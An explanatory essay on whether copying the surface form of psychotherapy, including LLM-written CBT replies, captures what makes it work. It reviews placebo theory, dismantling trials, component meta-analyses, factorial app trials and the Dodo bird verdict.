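# Does imitating the surface of an expert practice capture what makes it work?

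## What separates the form of a practice from what makes it work?

An outsider can learn to recognise skilled practices such as psychotherapy, teaching and scientific research by their visible habits. A therapist asks open questions and repeats back what the client has said; a scientist runs a control group and writes a methods section. People who want an expert's results often start by copying these habits. This works only sometimes, and psychotherapy researchers have argued about why since the 1930s. The question has become practical because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce an expert's words on request.

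### A model that writes like a therapist

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) assumes that certain habits of thinking and acting keep a person's distress going, and that the person can learn to change them. *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* describes one CBT exercise called "catch it, check it, change it". The client notices a thought ("everyone in that meeting took me for an idiot"), asks whether it is helpful or fits a known pattern of distorted thinking, and works out a fairer version. Sessions also usually have a fixed structure, with an agenda at the start and homework at the end.

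Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, tested a model on a written version of a therapist's job. In online CBT programmes like the one they studied, patients do exercises on a website and a therapist answers their messages. This programme was for people with persistent bodily symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. The researchers invented patient messages and collected replies from clinical psychologists who had worked in the programme and from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. They told the model to take the therapist's role, to be professional, empathic and helpful, and to follow a shortened copy of the treatment protocol. They kept its first reply regardless of quality. Without knowing which replies came from the model, 54 clinicians rated five pairs of replies on scales from 1 to 5.

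The two sets scored about the same. Overall quality averaged 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists, and adherence to the protocol averaged 4.13 for both. The model scored a little lower on helpfulness and somewhat higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08). The result probably understates how well a model can now write this way, since Llama 3.1 is far behind the leading models of late 2026.

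So the replies had the features that experienced clinicians look for, but no patient read them, so the study can't show whether they would help anyone. Five separate replies also don't make up a course of treatment. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) point out that models have done well at producing a single empathetic response, but few studies have examined their behaviour over a whole session. The written comments that 30 of the clinicians left were also less favourable than the scores. They described the model's replies as polished but generic, at times too empathetic, and not challenging enough, which could reinforce a patient's avoidance. Lamm and colleagues aren't sure why the comments and scores differed. The scales may have been too coarse, or clinicians with complaints may have been more likely to leave comments.

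Judgments of AI therapy also depend on the rater's experience. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* covered 103 simulated CBT sessions and found that raters with experience of therapy could reliably identify the AI and disliked it, whereas raters without that experience could not identify it and preferred it. In a survey reported in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees compared one transcript from a human therapist with one from ChatGPT and favoured the human's.

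Lamm and colleagues only prompted their model, meaning that they put instructions into the text it reads before it answers. Prompting leaves the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on chosen examples. *CCD-CBT* (2026), for instance, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 4,500 CBT dialogues. When the examples record what an expert did, fine-tuning is a kind of imitation learning, which trains a system to act as the expert acted.

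Fine-tuning may teach a model parts of the form that prompting misses. In *TherapyGym* (2026), all eight models tested did poorly at setting an agenda and assigning homework, and the paper suggests that these steps may need explicit fine-tuning. However, each conversation gave the therapist only five turns, which leaves little room for either step. Imitating the form more closely also wouldn't by itself show that the therapy works. *CCD-CBT* does measure emotional outcome, but its "client" is another language model, and the method predicts the client's mood after the session from the dialogue.

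### What the theory credits and what does the work

The surface form of a practice is everything an observer can record about it: its words, steps, order and manner. An active ingredient is a part that causes some of the benefit, so removing it without replacing it makes results worse. The same part can be both. For example, a therapist's question is surface form, but it may also help the client.

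Finding out takes a comparison, because many distressed people improve with time whatever anyone does. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. The groups then start out alike on average, and researchers can credit a later difference to the treatment. They usually report the difference as an effect size, written *d* or *g*:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

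The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 puts the average treated patient ahead of about 69% of the comparison group, and 0.2 puts that patient ahead of about 58%. The importance of an effect size depends on what was measured. *When ELIZA meets therapists* found a very large effect size of 1.63 in favour of ChatGPT over human therapists, but it measures how a panel scored written answers, not how any patient fared.

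That panel scored how well the answers fitted the "common factors" of therapy, which are things most therapies share, such as a trusting relationship, an explanation of the problem and the expectation of getting better. A specific ingredient is a technique that, according to one therapy's theory, makes patients improve, such as testing a belief against the evidence in CBT. Castonguay (1993), in *"Common factors" and "nonspecific variables"*, argues against treating the common factors as vague and purely interpersonal. Some techniques turn up in many therapies, and researchers have defined and measured therapists' empathy quite precisely.

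In *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry* (1986), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum draws the distinction that best keeps these ideas apart. He holds that every treatment comes with a theory of why it helps a given disorder. The parts that help, according to that theory, are the treatment's characteristic factors, and the rest are incidental. When a patient takes Prozac for depression, the drug fluoxetine is characteristic, while the capsule, the glass of water, the doctor's attention and the patient's hopes are incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic factors helps with that disorder.

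Under this definition, a placebo can have real effects and doesn't have to involve deception. A practitioner may sincerely believe in the characteristic factors while patients recover for other reasons. Grünbaum calls this an inadvertent placebo, and Gaab, Locher and Blease (2018) argue in *Placebo and Psychotherapy* that psychotherapy risks being one.

Whether a part of a treatment counts as characteristic or incidental also depends on the theory. A therapist's warmth is largely incidental in the theory behind CBT, but person-centred therapy treats it as one of the central parts of treatment. Calling a part "characteristic" therefore repeats a theory's claim about it, whereas whether it is "active" depends on what happens to patients without it. Somebody writing a treatment manual or a prompt has the theory's list of parts to work from, and that list may be wrong about which ones are active.

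Separating a treatment's form from what makes it work is harder for psychotherapy than for drugs. A drug company can make a capsule that lacks only the drug, but a therapist always knows which treatment he or she is giving. Gaab and colleagues describe a trial of CBT for depressed older people in which the control group got conversation that avoided emotional topics. If a patient complained that her daughter never visited, the therapist was to ask how many children she had. The control therefore removed ordinary sympathy as well as CBT. They also cite an analysis of 21 studies that compared a specific therapy with a placebo version. The therapy's advantage was *d* = 0.47 where the placebo sessions differed in number, length or format, and 0.15 where the structure matched. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average treated patient did better than 68% of the control group in the first case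 and 56% in the second. Other differences between the studies could have contributed, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent effect of technique came from weak controls.

Butler and Strupp, whom Castonguay quotes, held that nobody can separate technique from relationship even in principle, because a technique has no meaning outside the relationship in which a therapist uses it. If they are right, removing a technique always changes something else too, which makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers can still observe whether patients do worse, and they have run many "dismantling studies", randomised trials that compare a full psychotherapy treatment with the same treatment minus one part.

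### Three possibilities

A person or system could faithfully copy the surface form of a therapy. Whether this helps a client depends on how the form is connected to the benefit, and it could be connected in any of three ways.

The form itself may produce the benefit. If a client checks a frightening thought against the evidence and finds it doesn't hold up, it may not matter much who prompted the check or whether that person understood why it works. Internet-based CBT is the closest example. Much of it consists of explanations and exercises on a screen, and Lamm and colleagues describe it as an effective alternative to meeting a therapist in person. The example is imperfect because a human therapist usually sends messages alongside the exercises, and patients presumably expect the programme to help.

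The form of a practice may also be incidental to why it works. Kim, Wollburg and Roth tested this in a trial that Gaab and colleagues recount. Patients with panic disorder learned to change their breathing, with one group trained to raise the level of carbon dioxide in the breath and the other to lower it. According to the theory behind each training, the other should have been useless. Both groups improved by the same amount and stayed improved at follow-up, while patients on a waiting list did not change significantly. Patients' confidence that the training would work and their rating of their relationship with the therapist predicted improvement.

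The trial is strong evidence that the direction of the carbon dioxide change is not an active ingredient. It doesn't rule out technique altogether, because both groups practised attending to and controlling their breath, which may have helped. Similarly, two treatments that began as control conditions were later recognised as effective in their own right. Researchers devised interpersonal psychotherapy as a comparison for a drug trial, and present-centred therapy as a comparison for another psychotherapy.

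Lastly, the form may help only when the therapist uses it at the right moment for the right person. An agenda is useful to a client who drifts from one worry to the next, but a client who arrives with news of a death in the family needs the therapist to drop it. People who assess CBT assume this. Under the scoring rule in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), a therapist gets credit for a step they either did or "appropriately omitted", and the expert guide in *ODRA* (2026) lists rigidly putting the protocol ahead of the patient's own concerns as a mark of low skill. These rules reflect what clinicians believe about good therapy, but they don't show whether patients do better under therapists who score well.

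An ingredient is also hard to detect when its effect depends on timing. If challenging clients' beliefs improved results by 0.4 standard deviations for half of them and worsened results by the same amount for the other half, a trial that removed the challenging would find no average difference. A reader might then conclude that challenging beliefs had no effect.

All three connections can hold within one treatment, for different parts of it, but they imply different results for a copy. If the benefit comes from the steps, a faithful copy should work, and a more faithful one should work better. If it comes from trust and expectation, a clumsy copy might work as well as a perfect one, provided clients believe in it. If it depends on timing, a transcript could show all the right moves in the right proportions even though the therapy was bad.

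### Going through the motions

The best-known warning about copying a practice's form without what makes it work is *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology by the physicist Richard Feynman (1974). In Feynman's telling, islanders in the South Seas had watched aircraft bring in goods during the Second World War and wanted this to happen again. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed. He thought much educational and psychological research was like this, and he listed the efficacy of psychotherapy among the subjects he suspected nobody knew anything about. He thought such research lacked a habit of honesty that goes beyond not lying and requires researchers to report everything that might make their own results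 invalid.

His example of research done properly shows how to find what makes a practice work. An experimenter named Young wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they kept going back to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors to match, changed the smells and covered the corridor, and the rats could still tell which door it was. They lost track only when he set the corridor in sand, because they had been going by the sound of the floor under their feet. Young found the cue by removing candidates one after another, and most onlookers would not have guessed it.

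The airstrip comparison fits therapy less closely. A runway where no planes land has obviously failed, but a therapy that lacks its supposed active ingredient may still satisfy many clients, as the two breathing trainings did, because the copy included something helpful that its makers had not identified.

David Chapman takes up the cargo cult metaphor in *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, an essay on the website Meaningness, and defends imitation up to a point. Chapman argues that scientists start by going through the motions without seeing the point, and that some gradually come to understand why the methods work and can then invent their own. Imitation can succeed without understanding, he argues, since hardly anyone who rides a bicycle could explain how it stays up. Besides a model to copy, learners need to work alongside people who already know how, who give them small real tasks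 and correct their mistakes, as a driving instructor does. But Chapman thinks almost all scientists stay stuck at the imitation stage.

Feynman's complaint therefore still applies to anyone who copies without correction. For those who do correct their copying, the question is what they correct. A trainee therapist can find out over months whether clients are recovering. Lamm and colleagues also used feedback when they prepared their model, but they were correcting how its replies read, revising the prompt through several drafts until they judged the replies appropriate.

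## Does a therapy still work when a part is removed?

In a dismantling study, researchers leave out one step of a therapy manual for some of the clients to help find out which steps to keep. A therapist can't learn this by watching clients recover in ordinary treatment, because each client gets all the steps together.

### Taking a part out, or putting one in

A dismantling study begins with a treatment that has already done well in trials. The researchers choose a part that should be important according to the treatment's theory and write a second version of the manual without it. The shorter version still has to make sense as a therapy, or clients and therapists won't take it seriously. The researchers then randomly assign clients to one version or the other and compare their symptoms when treatment ends and, in most studies, again some months later. Machine-learning researchers do much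 the same to AI systems and call it ablation.

In an additive study, everyone gets an established treatment and half of the clients also get an extra part. Like a dismantling study, it compares a therapy with and without one part, but the motives tend to differ, as Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013) point out in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* Researchers usually add a part because they expect it to help, and often remove one because they suspect it is useless. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies that Bell and colleagues collected tested the eye movements in EMDR, a trauma therapy in which the client recalls a distressing memory while following the therapist's moving fingers. Researchers seem to have run many of those ten to debunk the eye movements.

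Both designs avoid sham therapy, such as the conversations in which a therapist had to steer patients away from their feelings. Each group gets a real treatment, with a similar relationship with the therapist and similar hopes of recovery, and therapists are less reluctant to deliver it than a sham. Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, consider these designs the closest thing to a gold standard for testing whether a specific ingredient works.

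Ahn and Wampold's main example is a 1996 trial by Jacobson and colleagues of cognitive therapy for depression, the form of CBT that Aaron Beck developed. According to Beck's manual, depressed people hold deep-seated negative beliefs, called core schemas, and get better when therapy changes those beliefs. But cognitive therapy also includes other work, and Jacobson and colleagues separated the treatment into three layers. The first is behavioural activation, which gets clients to plan and carry out rewarding activities again. The second adds training in coping with upsetting events and the automatic thoughts that accompany them. The third adds work on the core schemas.

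Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned each client to behavioural activation alone, activation plus work on automatic thoughts, or the complete therapy. If Beck's theory was right, the complete therapy should have worked best. They wrote that the theory would be in question if activation alone worked as well.

Activation alone did about as well as the complete therapy. Bell and colleagues put the complete therapy's average advantage over the two shorter ones at *d* = −0.06 at the end of treatment and −0.02 at follow-up, meaning the shorter ones did very slightly better. Over two years, activation alone also prevented relapse as well as the complete therapy did. The trial helped revive behavioural activation as a treatment in its own right.

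The estimate is imprecise, though. Each group had between 42 and 55 clients at the end of treatment, 146 in all. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.45 to 0.33. So the result is consistent with the complete therapy being better by a third of a standard deviation.

Many people also read more into the result than the design allows. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, argues that it doesn't necessarily mean activation is the essential part of cognitive therapy. Every group got activation, so no group shows what happens without it. Rehm also raises a problem with the order of the parts, which Bell and colleagues take up. Clients tend to improve most in the early weeks, so whichever part comes first looks effective, and a part that would have come later looks unnecessary.

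### What the pooled trials found

Because single trials are so imprecise, reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. Ahn and Wampold combined 27 comparisons from 20 studies published in four journals in the 1990s. The versions with fewer parts did slightly better on average (*d* = −0.20), but the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ahn and Wampold concluded that the parts theory singles out are not responsible for the benefits of therapy, which left the factors common to all therapies as the likely explanation.

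Some of their comparisons used the same group of clients twice. When Bell and colleagues reworked the set so that each study counted once, the average shrank to −0.08. They then searched more widely and found 66 studies from 1980 to 2010, with 3,244 participants and problems ranging from phobias to tension headaches and marital conflict. They analyzed the two designs separately. In the 30 dismantling studies, the full treatment had practically no advantage on the problem it was meant to treat (*d* = 0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.12). In the additive studies, clients who got the extra part had a small advantage when therapy ended (*d* = 0.14) and a larger one at follow-up (*d* = 0.28, or 0.24 without one outlying study).

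Extra attention probably doesn't explain the gain, because most additive studies gave both groups the same number of sessions and found the same advantage as the rest. The researchers' enthusiasm for the part they had added might explain some of it. Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold reanalysed the data in 2015 with methods designed for repeated measurements and couldn't reproduce the growth at follow-up. If the growth is real, it isn't trivial. Bell and colleagues remark that an antidepressant that beat its predecessor by 0.28 would probably count as a breakthrough.

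Headaches and marital problems are so different that it helps to look at a single disorder. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues, 2021) identifies three earlier reviews of dismantling studies. The latest, from 2019, dealt only with adult depression and covered 16 trials with 22 comparisons and 1,146 patients. Full treatments beat reduced ones by *g* = 0.21, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39. The reviewers did not conclude that the removed parts matter, although the result seems to contradict Ahn and Wampold. They rated only one of the 16 trials as having a low risk of bias, and bias alone could have produced a difference of that size. They said that nobody yet knows whether specific parts of these therapies work, and that nobody has shown that the common factors account for the whole effect.

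Two results in that review still stand out. In three small trials, patients who got CBT without behavioural activation did worse than patients who got both, by *g* = 0.46 (interval 0.01 to 0.91), so the loss could be anything from negligible to very large. The one trial of decent size and quality found that teaching patients to regulate their emotions improved the results of CBT. Its first author wrote the manual for that training, so other researchers need to repeat the trial.

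### From "no difference" to "no effect"

People often move quickly from a trial in which the reduced therapy did as well to the conclusion that the missing part does nothing. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The full treatment helps clients.
2. Clients in the reduced group did without the part, and nothing took its place.
3. If the part helped, clients without it would have done worse on average.
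4. The trial was big enough to show such a difference, and it showed none.
5. So the part is not an active ingredient.

Few people would dispute that the full treatments in these reviews help. The other premises are more doubtful, and the easiest to check is the one about the size of the trials.

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups, the number of people required is roughly:

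people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detection. To detect *d* = 0.2, each group needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

An effect of about 0.2 is a reasonable target. Bell and colleagues cite an average advantage of 0.48 for active treatments over placebo. A part responsible for half of that would be very important, and removing it would reduce the benefit by 0.24, which takes over 250 people per group to detect. The groups in their 66 studies averaged 23 people. A trial that small can reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.84, which is larger than the whole advantage of therapy over placebo. If the true loss were 0.2, the trial would have about a one in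 ten chance of finding a significant difference. A typical dismantling study is therefore likely to find no significant difference whether or not the part matters.

Low power can't explain the pooled result, however. The 30 dismantling studies together give an interval of −0.11 to 0.12, which is narrow enough to make an average loss of 0.2 very unlikely. But this is an average over very different parts, many of which the researchers had picked because they looked superfluous. If removing one part in five made clients' outcomes worse by 0.4, and removing any of the others had no effect, the average loss would be 0.08, which is still within the interval.

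Ahn and Wampold anticipated this objection. They argued that if some parts mattered and others didn't, the results would vary more from study to study than expected by chance, and they found no such extra variation. But in trials with 23 people per group, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.29 in the results. The mixture just described would raise that to about 0.34, and a few dozen studies would often be too few to detect the difference. Ahn and Wampold caution that their test for such variation can have low power.

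The premise that nothing took the missing part's place fails for a more ordinary reason. A therapist who may not discuss automatic thoughts still has an hour to fill, and usually fills it with more of the remaining therapy. The trial then compares the part with extra time on everything else. That comparison is useful for planning treatment, but it could show no difference even if every part helps. Therapists may also stray from the shorter manual. When a client in the activation group says "there's no point in going, they all hate me," it's natural to question that belief, which therapists in that group aren't supposed to do. As Furukawa and colleagues point out, unless somebody monitors face-to-face sessions, it's hard to know whether therapists delivered the intended parts and no others. Clients may also test their thoughts on their own, since going to the party is one way to find out whether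 everyone there hates them.

Even with perfect monitoring, a useful part can look useless if another part does the same job. Bell and colleagues give an example from cancer care. If chemotherapy with radiation worked no better than either treatment alone, each might be enough by itself, and nobody would credit the doctor's bedside manner for the recoveries. The same could be true of behavioural activation and testing beliefs. Separate dismantling studies would then find that therapists can drop either one, but dropping both would leave a therapy that no longer worked.

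A trial that removes one part can also overstate what that part does by itself. If two parts help only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit.

The remaining step, from "the part helps" to "clients do worse on average without it", fails when a part helps some clients and harms others, as in the earlier example of challenging beliefs. There is a hint of this in a 2006 trial by Dimidjian and colleagues, in which behavioural activation appeared to do better than cognitive therapy for severely depressed patients in particular. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT) in Severe Depression?*, note that nobody had replicated this result. A similar reversal can occur over time. Thackwray and colleagues gave people with bulimia behaviour therapy, either alone or with cognitive therapy. The group without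 cognitive therapy looked better when treatment ended, but six months later only 38% of them had fully recovered, against 69% of those who had received it. Each group had only 13 people, so this too may be chance.

The argument therefore needs much better trials than the ones usually used to support it. But these objections aren't evidence that the missing parts help, and some probably don't. In a trial of CBT for panic disorder by Schmidt and colleagues, the group that skipped breathing retraining did slightly better on several measures than the group that had it.

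### Estimating what each part adds

Exposure, in which clients deliberately face what they fear, is the most plausible candidate for an active ingredient in the treatment of anxiety. Foa and colleagues tested it in 1984 with people who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. One group practised exposure (for example, touching something they thought contaminated), another practised not carrying out their rituals afterwards, and a third did both. Bell and colleagues calculate that doing both beat doing one by *d* = 0.75 at the end of treatment and 0.40 at follow-up, but both figures are uncertain because each group had only 9 to 12 people. In panic disorder, Öst and colleagues found that exposure alone did as well as full CBT (*d* = −0.05, with 63 people). That suggests exposure can work without the rest of CBT, but, as in the Jacobson trial, no group went without it.

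Most of the hundreds of other CBT trials can't directly show whether a therapy still works when a part is removed. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* (2025) describes a literature in which nearly all trials compare a whole package with an inactive control. Comparing packages with each other rarely helps either. In *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* (2026), six kinds of treatment reduced post-traumatic stress symptoms more than inactive controls did, but none was significantly better than another.

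Component network meta-analysis tries to estimate the effect of each part by combining these trials. Researchers list the parts in every group of every trial, including parts such as "waiting" and "meeting the therapist in person". They assume that a package's effect is the sum of its parts' effects, then find the part effects that best fit all the trials together. Suppose one trial finds that education plus exposure beats education plus relaxation by 3 points, and another finds that adding relaxation to education makes patients 1 point worse. Exposure must then add 2 points to education, even if no trial compared education plus exposure with education alone. Patients are still randomly assigned within each trial, but the estimates for single parts depend on the trials being similar enough to combine.

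*Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 72 studies with 4,064 participants and divided the treatments into 12 parts. Treatments did better when they took place face to face and when they included interoceptive exposure, in which patients deliberately bring on the bodily sensations of panic, for instance by breathing fast until they are dizzy, though the separate estimates for these two parts were quite uncertain. The clearest result was that packages with muscle relaxation led to fewer remissions. Breathing retraining did little for remission, but patients who received it seemed slightly less likely to drop out, which is a reason to keep it that would not show up in a comparison of symptoms.

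Pompoli and colleagues also compared the best combination of parts with the worst, since a clinic could offer either as evidence-based CBT. The odds of remission were 7.69 times higher with the best package. If 20% of patients reached remission with the worst package, about 66% would with the best. But the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1.75 to 33.33, which in the same example means a remission rate of 30% to 89% with the best package. The best package also included meeting a therapist in person and the worst didn't, so technique accounts for only some of the gap. And choosing the best and worst parts after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the difference.

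Relaxation did badly again when Furukawa and colleagues studied internet CBT for depression. They had 76 trials, with individual records for 11,704 participants in 48 of them. An online programme gives everyone the same material, so no therapist can fill a gap. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Including behavioural activation lowered the final score by 1.83 points (interval 0.80 to 2.90), and including relaxation raised it by 1.20 (0.17 to 2.27). They found no good case for including cognitive restructuring, the work on thoughts that gives cognitive therapy its name.

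Relaxation may not be harmful in itself. In the panic trials, patients who learned it still did better than patients on a waiting list. Pompoli and colleagues suggest that it takes time away from something more useful. If so, a part's value depends on what it displaces, and adding parts to a manual can make the therapy less effective.

Like the dismantling studies, this method can miss interactions between parts. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (2026) states the usual assumption that parts have no interaction effects. This excludes the possibility that two parts duplicate each other or work only together. Pompoli and colleagues checked several pairs and found no significant interactions, but they say their data were too sparse to rule them out. Parts with the same label can also differ from trial to trial. In *Components and Delivery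 Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia* (2024), about half of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

A factorial trial avoids some of these problems by randomising each part separately in one study. With two parts there are four groups: neither part, the first alone, the second alone, and both. To estimate what the first part adds, researchers compare everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, and half of each side also got the second part. They use the same participants to estimate what the second part adds, so testing more parts doesn't require more people if they want only the average effect of each.

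Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022), in *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, tested five CBT skills: self-monitoring, behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, assertiveness and problem-solving. Each skill could be included or left out, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and an app randomly assigned students to them. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,051 people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Five separate two-group trials with the same power would have needed over 5,000. Apps have made psychotherapy trials on this scale possible, which Bell and colleagues had thought virtually impossible. RESiLIENT, a later Japanese trial of CBT skills taught by app, enrolled more than 5,000 people between September 2022 and February 2024 (*Digital behavior therapy for insomnia in the general population*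 and *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, both 2026).

None of the five skills made a detectable difference to the students' depression after eight weeks. The most promising, behavioural activation, had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and its interval excluded any benefit above 0.16. It lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.17 points, about a tenth of what Furukawa and colleagues had estimated from the earlier trials. Low power can't explain the result this time, and neither can improvisation by therapists, because an app delivered the skills.

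Both results may be right. The students had mild symptoms, with an average score of 8 out of 27 at the start, which left little room for improvement, and they spent about 27 minutes on each skill. For people like them, the randomised comparison is the better evidence. It is much weaker evidence about a patient with major depression who practises activation for three months. Students taught cognitive restructuring or assertiveness reported getting better at that skill, but neither group was less depressed than the students who had not been taught it. It is harder to attribute this finding to too little training.

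The trial could still have missed a real effect if the skills are redundant. Suppose any one of the five skills is enough to improve a student's mood by 0.4 standard deviations, and further skills add nothing. Each skill would then make a difference only for the one in 16 students who got none of the other four. Its average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, far too small for this trial to detect. A proper test would compare students who got at least one skill with students who got none, but only about 34 students were assigned to get none.

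Scores fell by about two points whether or not each skill was included. All the students took an introductory lesson on stress, filled in a weekly questionnaire about their mood and received encouraging emails. There was no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from those things and how much would have happened anyway.

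## How much of the benefit comes from what all therapies share?

The students in the app trial improved by about the same amount whichever skills they learned. In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that rival schools of therapy also seemed to get comparable results, and he suggested that they worked through things they had in common. He compared them to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo ends a race by declaring that "everybody has won, and all must have prizes". Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky reviewed the available trials in 1975 and agreed with him. The idea that therapies work about equally well became known as the Dodo bird verdict.

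The verdict is a claim about results. Rosenzweig's suggestion about common factors is one explanation of those results, and it could be wrong even if the verdict is true.

### Testing the Dodo bird verdict

Early meta-analyses compared therapies indirectly, by how far each beat its own control group, although the trials differed in their patients, questionnaires and length of treatment. *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) used only trials that had compared therapies head to head. The researchers searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 for trials of "bona fide" therapies, meaning treatments seriously intended to work. The therapist needed at least a master's degree and had to adapt the treatment to the patient. The treatment also had to meet two of four conditions, such as having a manual or belonging to an established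 approach. These criteria excluded placebo therapies, and the researchers also left out dismantling studies.

Pooling such trials is awkward because the direction of each result is arbitrary. If CBT beats psychodynamic therapy (which works on unconscious conflicts and past relationships) by 0.3, the result could equally well go in as 0.3 or −0.3. Wampold and colleagues gave each result a random sign, which pushes the average towards zero, and then looked at the spread. If therapies really differ, large differences should turn up more often than chance would produce. They measured this with a statistic called *Q*:

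*Q* = the sum, over all comparisons, of (effect size² ÷ sampling variance)

The sampling variance is the variation that chance alone produces in a trial of that size. If no two therapies truly differed, *Q* should be close to the number of comparisons minus one, or 276 for the 277 comparisons here. *Q* was 241, so the results varied slightly less than chance would predict.

The researchers also averaged the differences with every sign made positive, as if the better-scoring therapy had really been better each time. This exaggerates the true difference, but the average was still only about 0.2. For comparison, they cite an advantage of 0.42 for placebo therapies over no treatment. The differences were no larger in more recent trials or in trials of therapies that experts rated as very dissimilar.

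But a test of the whole set can easily miss a few real differences. If one pair of therapies in 50 truly differed by 0.5 and the rest not at all, the expected *Q* with 25 people per group would rise only from 276 to about 293, well within the range of chance. The choice of trials matters too. In *Psykoterapi og problematiske kakediagrammer* ("Psychotherapy and problematic pie charts"), a critique in the Norwegian psychologists' journal, Solem (2026) recounts objections that Crits-Christoph raised in 1997. Only 45% of the trials had participants with a diagnosed disorder. Most compared one kind of CBT with another, four included psychodynamic therapy, and none dealt with family therapy. Some measured recovery from obsessive-compulsive disorder with a depression questionnaire. Wampold and colleagues also warned against concluding that all therapies work equally well for all disorders.

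In 2014, Marcus and colleagues repeated the exercise with trials published in the same journals between 1997 and 2012, but analysed the symptoms each treatment mainly targeted separately from all other outcomes. On the target symptoms, the therapies differed by more than chance would predict. The average difference, ignoring which therapy did better, was 0.29. The same calculation on patients' scores before treatment, when random assignment guarantees no true difference, gave 0.11. Subtracting this from 0.29 leaves 0.18, which is a fairer estimate of how much the therapies differ. On secondary measures, the corresponding estimate was 0.08.

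*In pursuit of truth* (Wampold, Flückiger and colleagues, 2017) argues that these differences are too small to support claims that CBT is superior. Some of Marcus and colleagues' conclusions changed when they left out one social anxiety trial, which had an effect size of 1.14 and which Wampold and colleagues consider flawed. But 0.18 is an average, and Marcus and colleagues noted that the biggest differences came from trials in which a treatment aimed at one specific symptom, such as tics or panic attacks, beat a less focused one. They thought it would be irresponsible to withhold those treatments from people with such symptoms, but that the choice of manual would matter little for most other clients.

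### Therapies that beat other therapies

DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, object to averaging across disorders. They compare it to asking whether insulin or an antibiotic is the better treatment without saying what is wrong with the patient. They name four disorders for which one therapy has repeatedly beaten another. Exposure combined with preventing rituals did better than muscle relaxation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. David Clark's cognitive therapy for panic disorder did better than applied relaxation in three trials. Exposure beat supportive counselling for post-traumatic stress, and group CBT beat an education and support group for social phobia.

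When a study finds that one therapy works better than another, defenders of the Dodo bird verdict have two standard replies. The losing treatment may not have been bona fide, or the researchers may have favoured the winner and trained or supervised its therapists better. Some evidence supports the second reply. In a review of 29 meta-analyses, researchers' allegiance to a therapy correlated at 0.26 with how well it did.

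The replies are stronger for some of the four disorders than for others. Heimberg and colleagues, who ran the first of the social phobia trials, described the education and support group as a placebo, so beating it doesn't show that a treatment would beat a rival therapy. Applied relaxation, however, is a serious treatment for panic. Lars-Göran Öst, who had developed it, ran one of the three trials in which it lost, and favouritism would have pushed that result the other way. Muscle relaxation also did badly in the component analysis of panic trials described earlier. The panic results are therefore good evidence that a caring therapist with a believable procedure isn't always enough.

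Later meta-analyses have had mixed results. In *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) collected 23 pooled comparisons of one type of therapy with others, published since 2010. Ten found a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the difference was 0.25 or less. One of the larger differences, 0.43, favoured EMDR (eye-movement therapy) over CBT for post-traumatic stress, and both are bona fide therapies. Researchers' allegiance might still explain that difference. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that few reviewers have checked systematically for allegiance or sham comparisons, so nobody knows how many of the differences would remain after accounting for them.

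Errors are also easy to make when the expected differences are so small. *In pursuit of truth* describes a 2014 reanalysis that reported an advantage for CBT in anxiety disorders. The reanalysis used a standard error instead of a standard deviation, which made one trial's effect ten times too large. After the correction, CBT's advantage on anxiety symptoms was 0.14 and no longer statistically significant.

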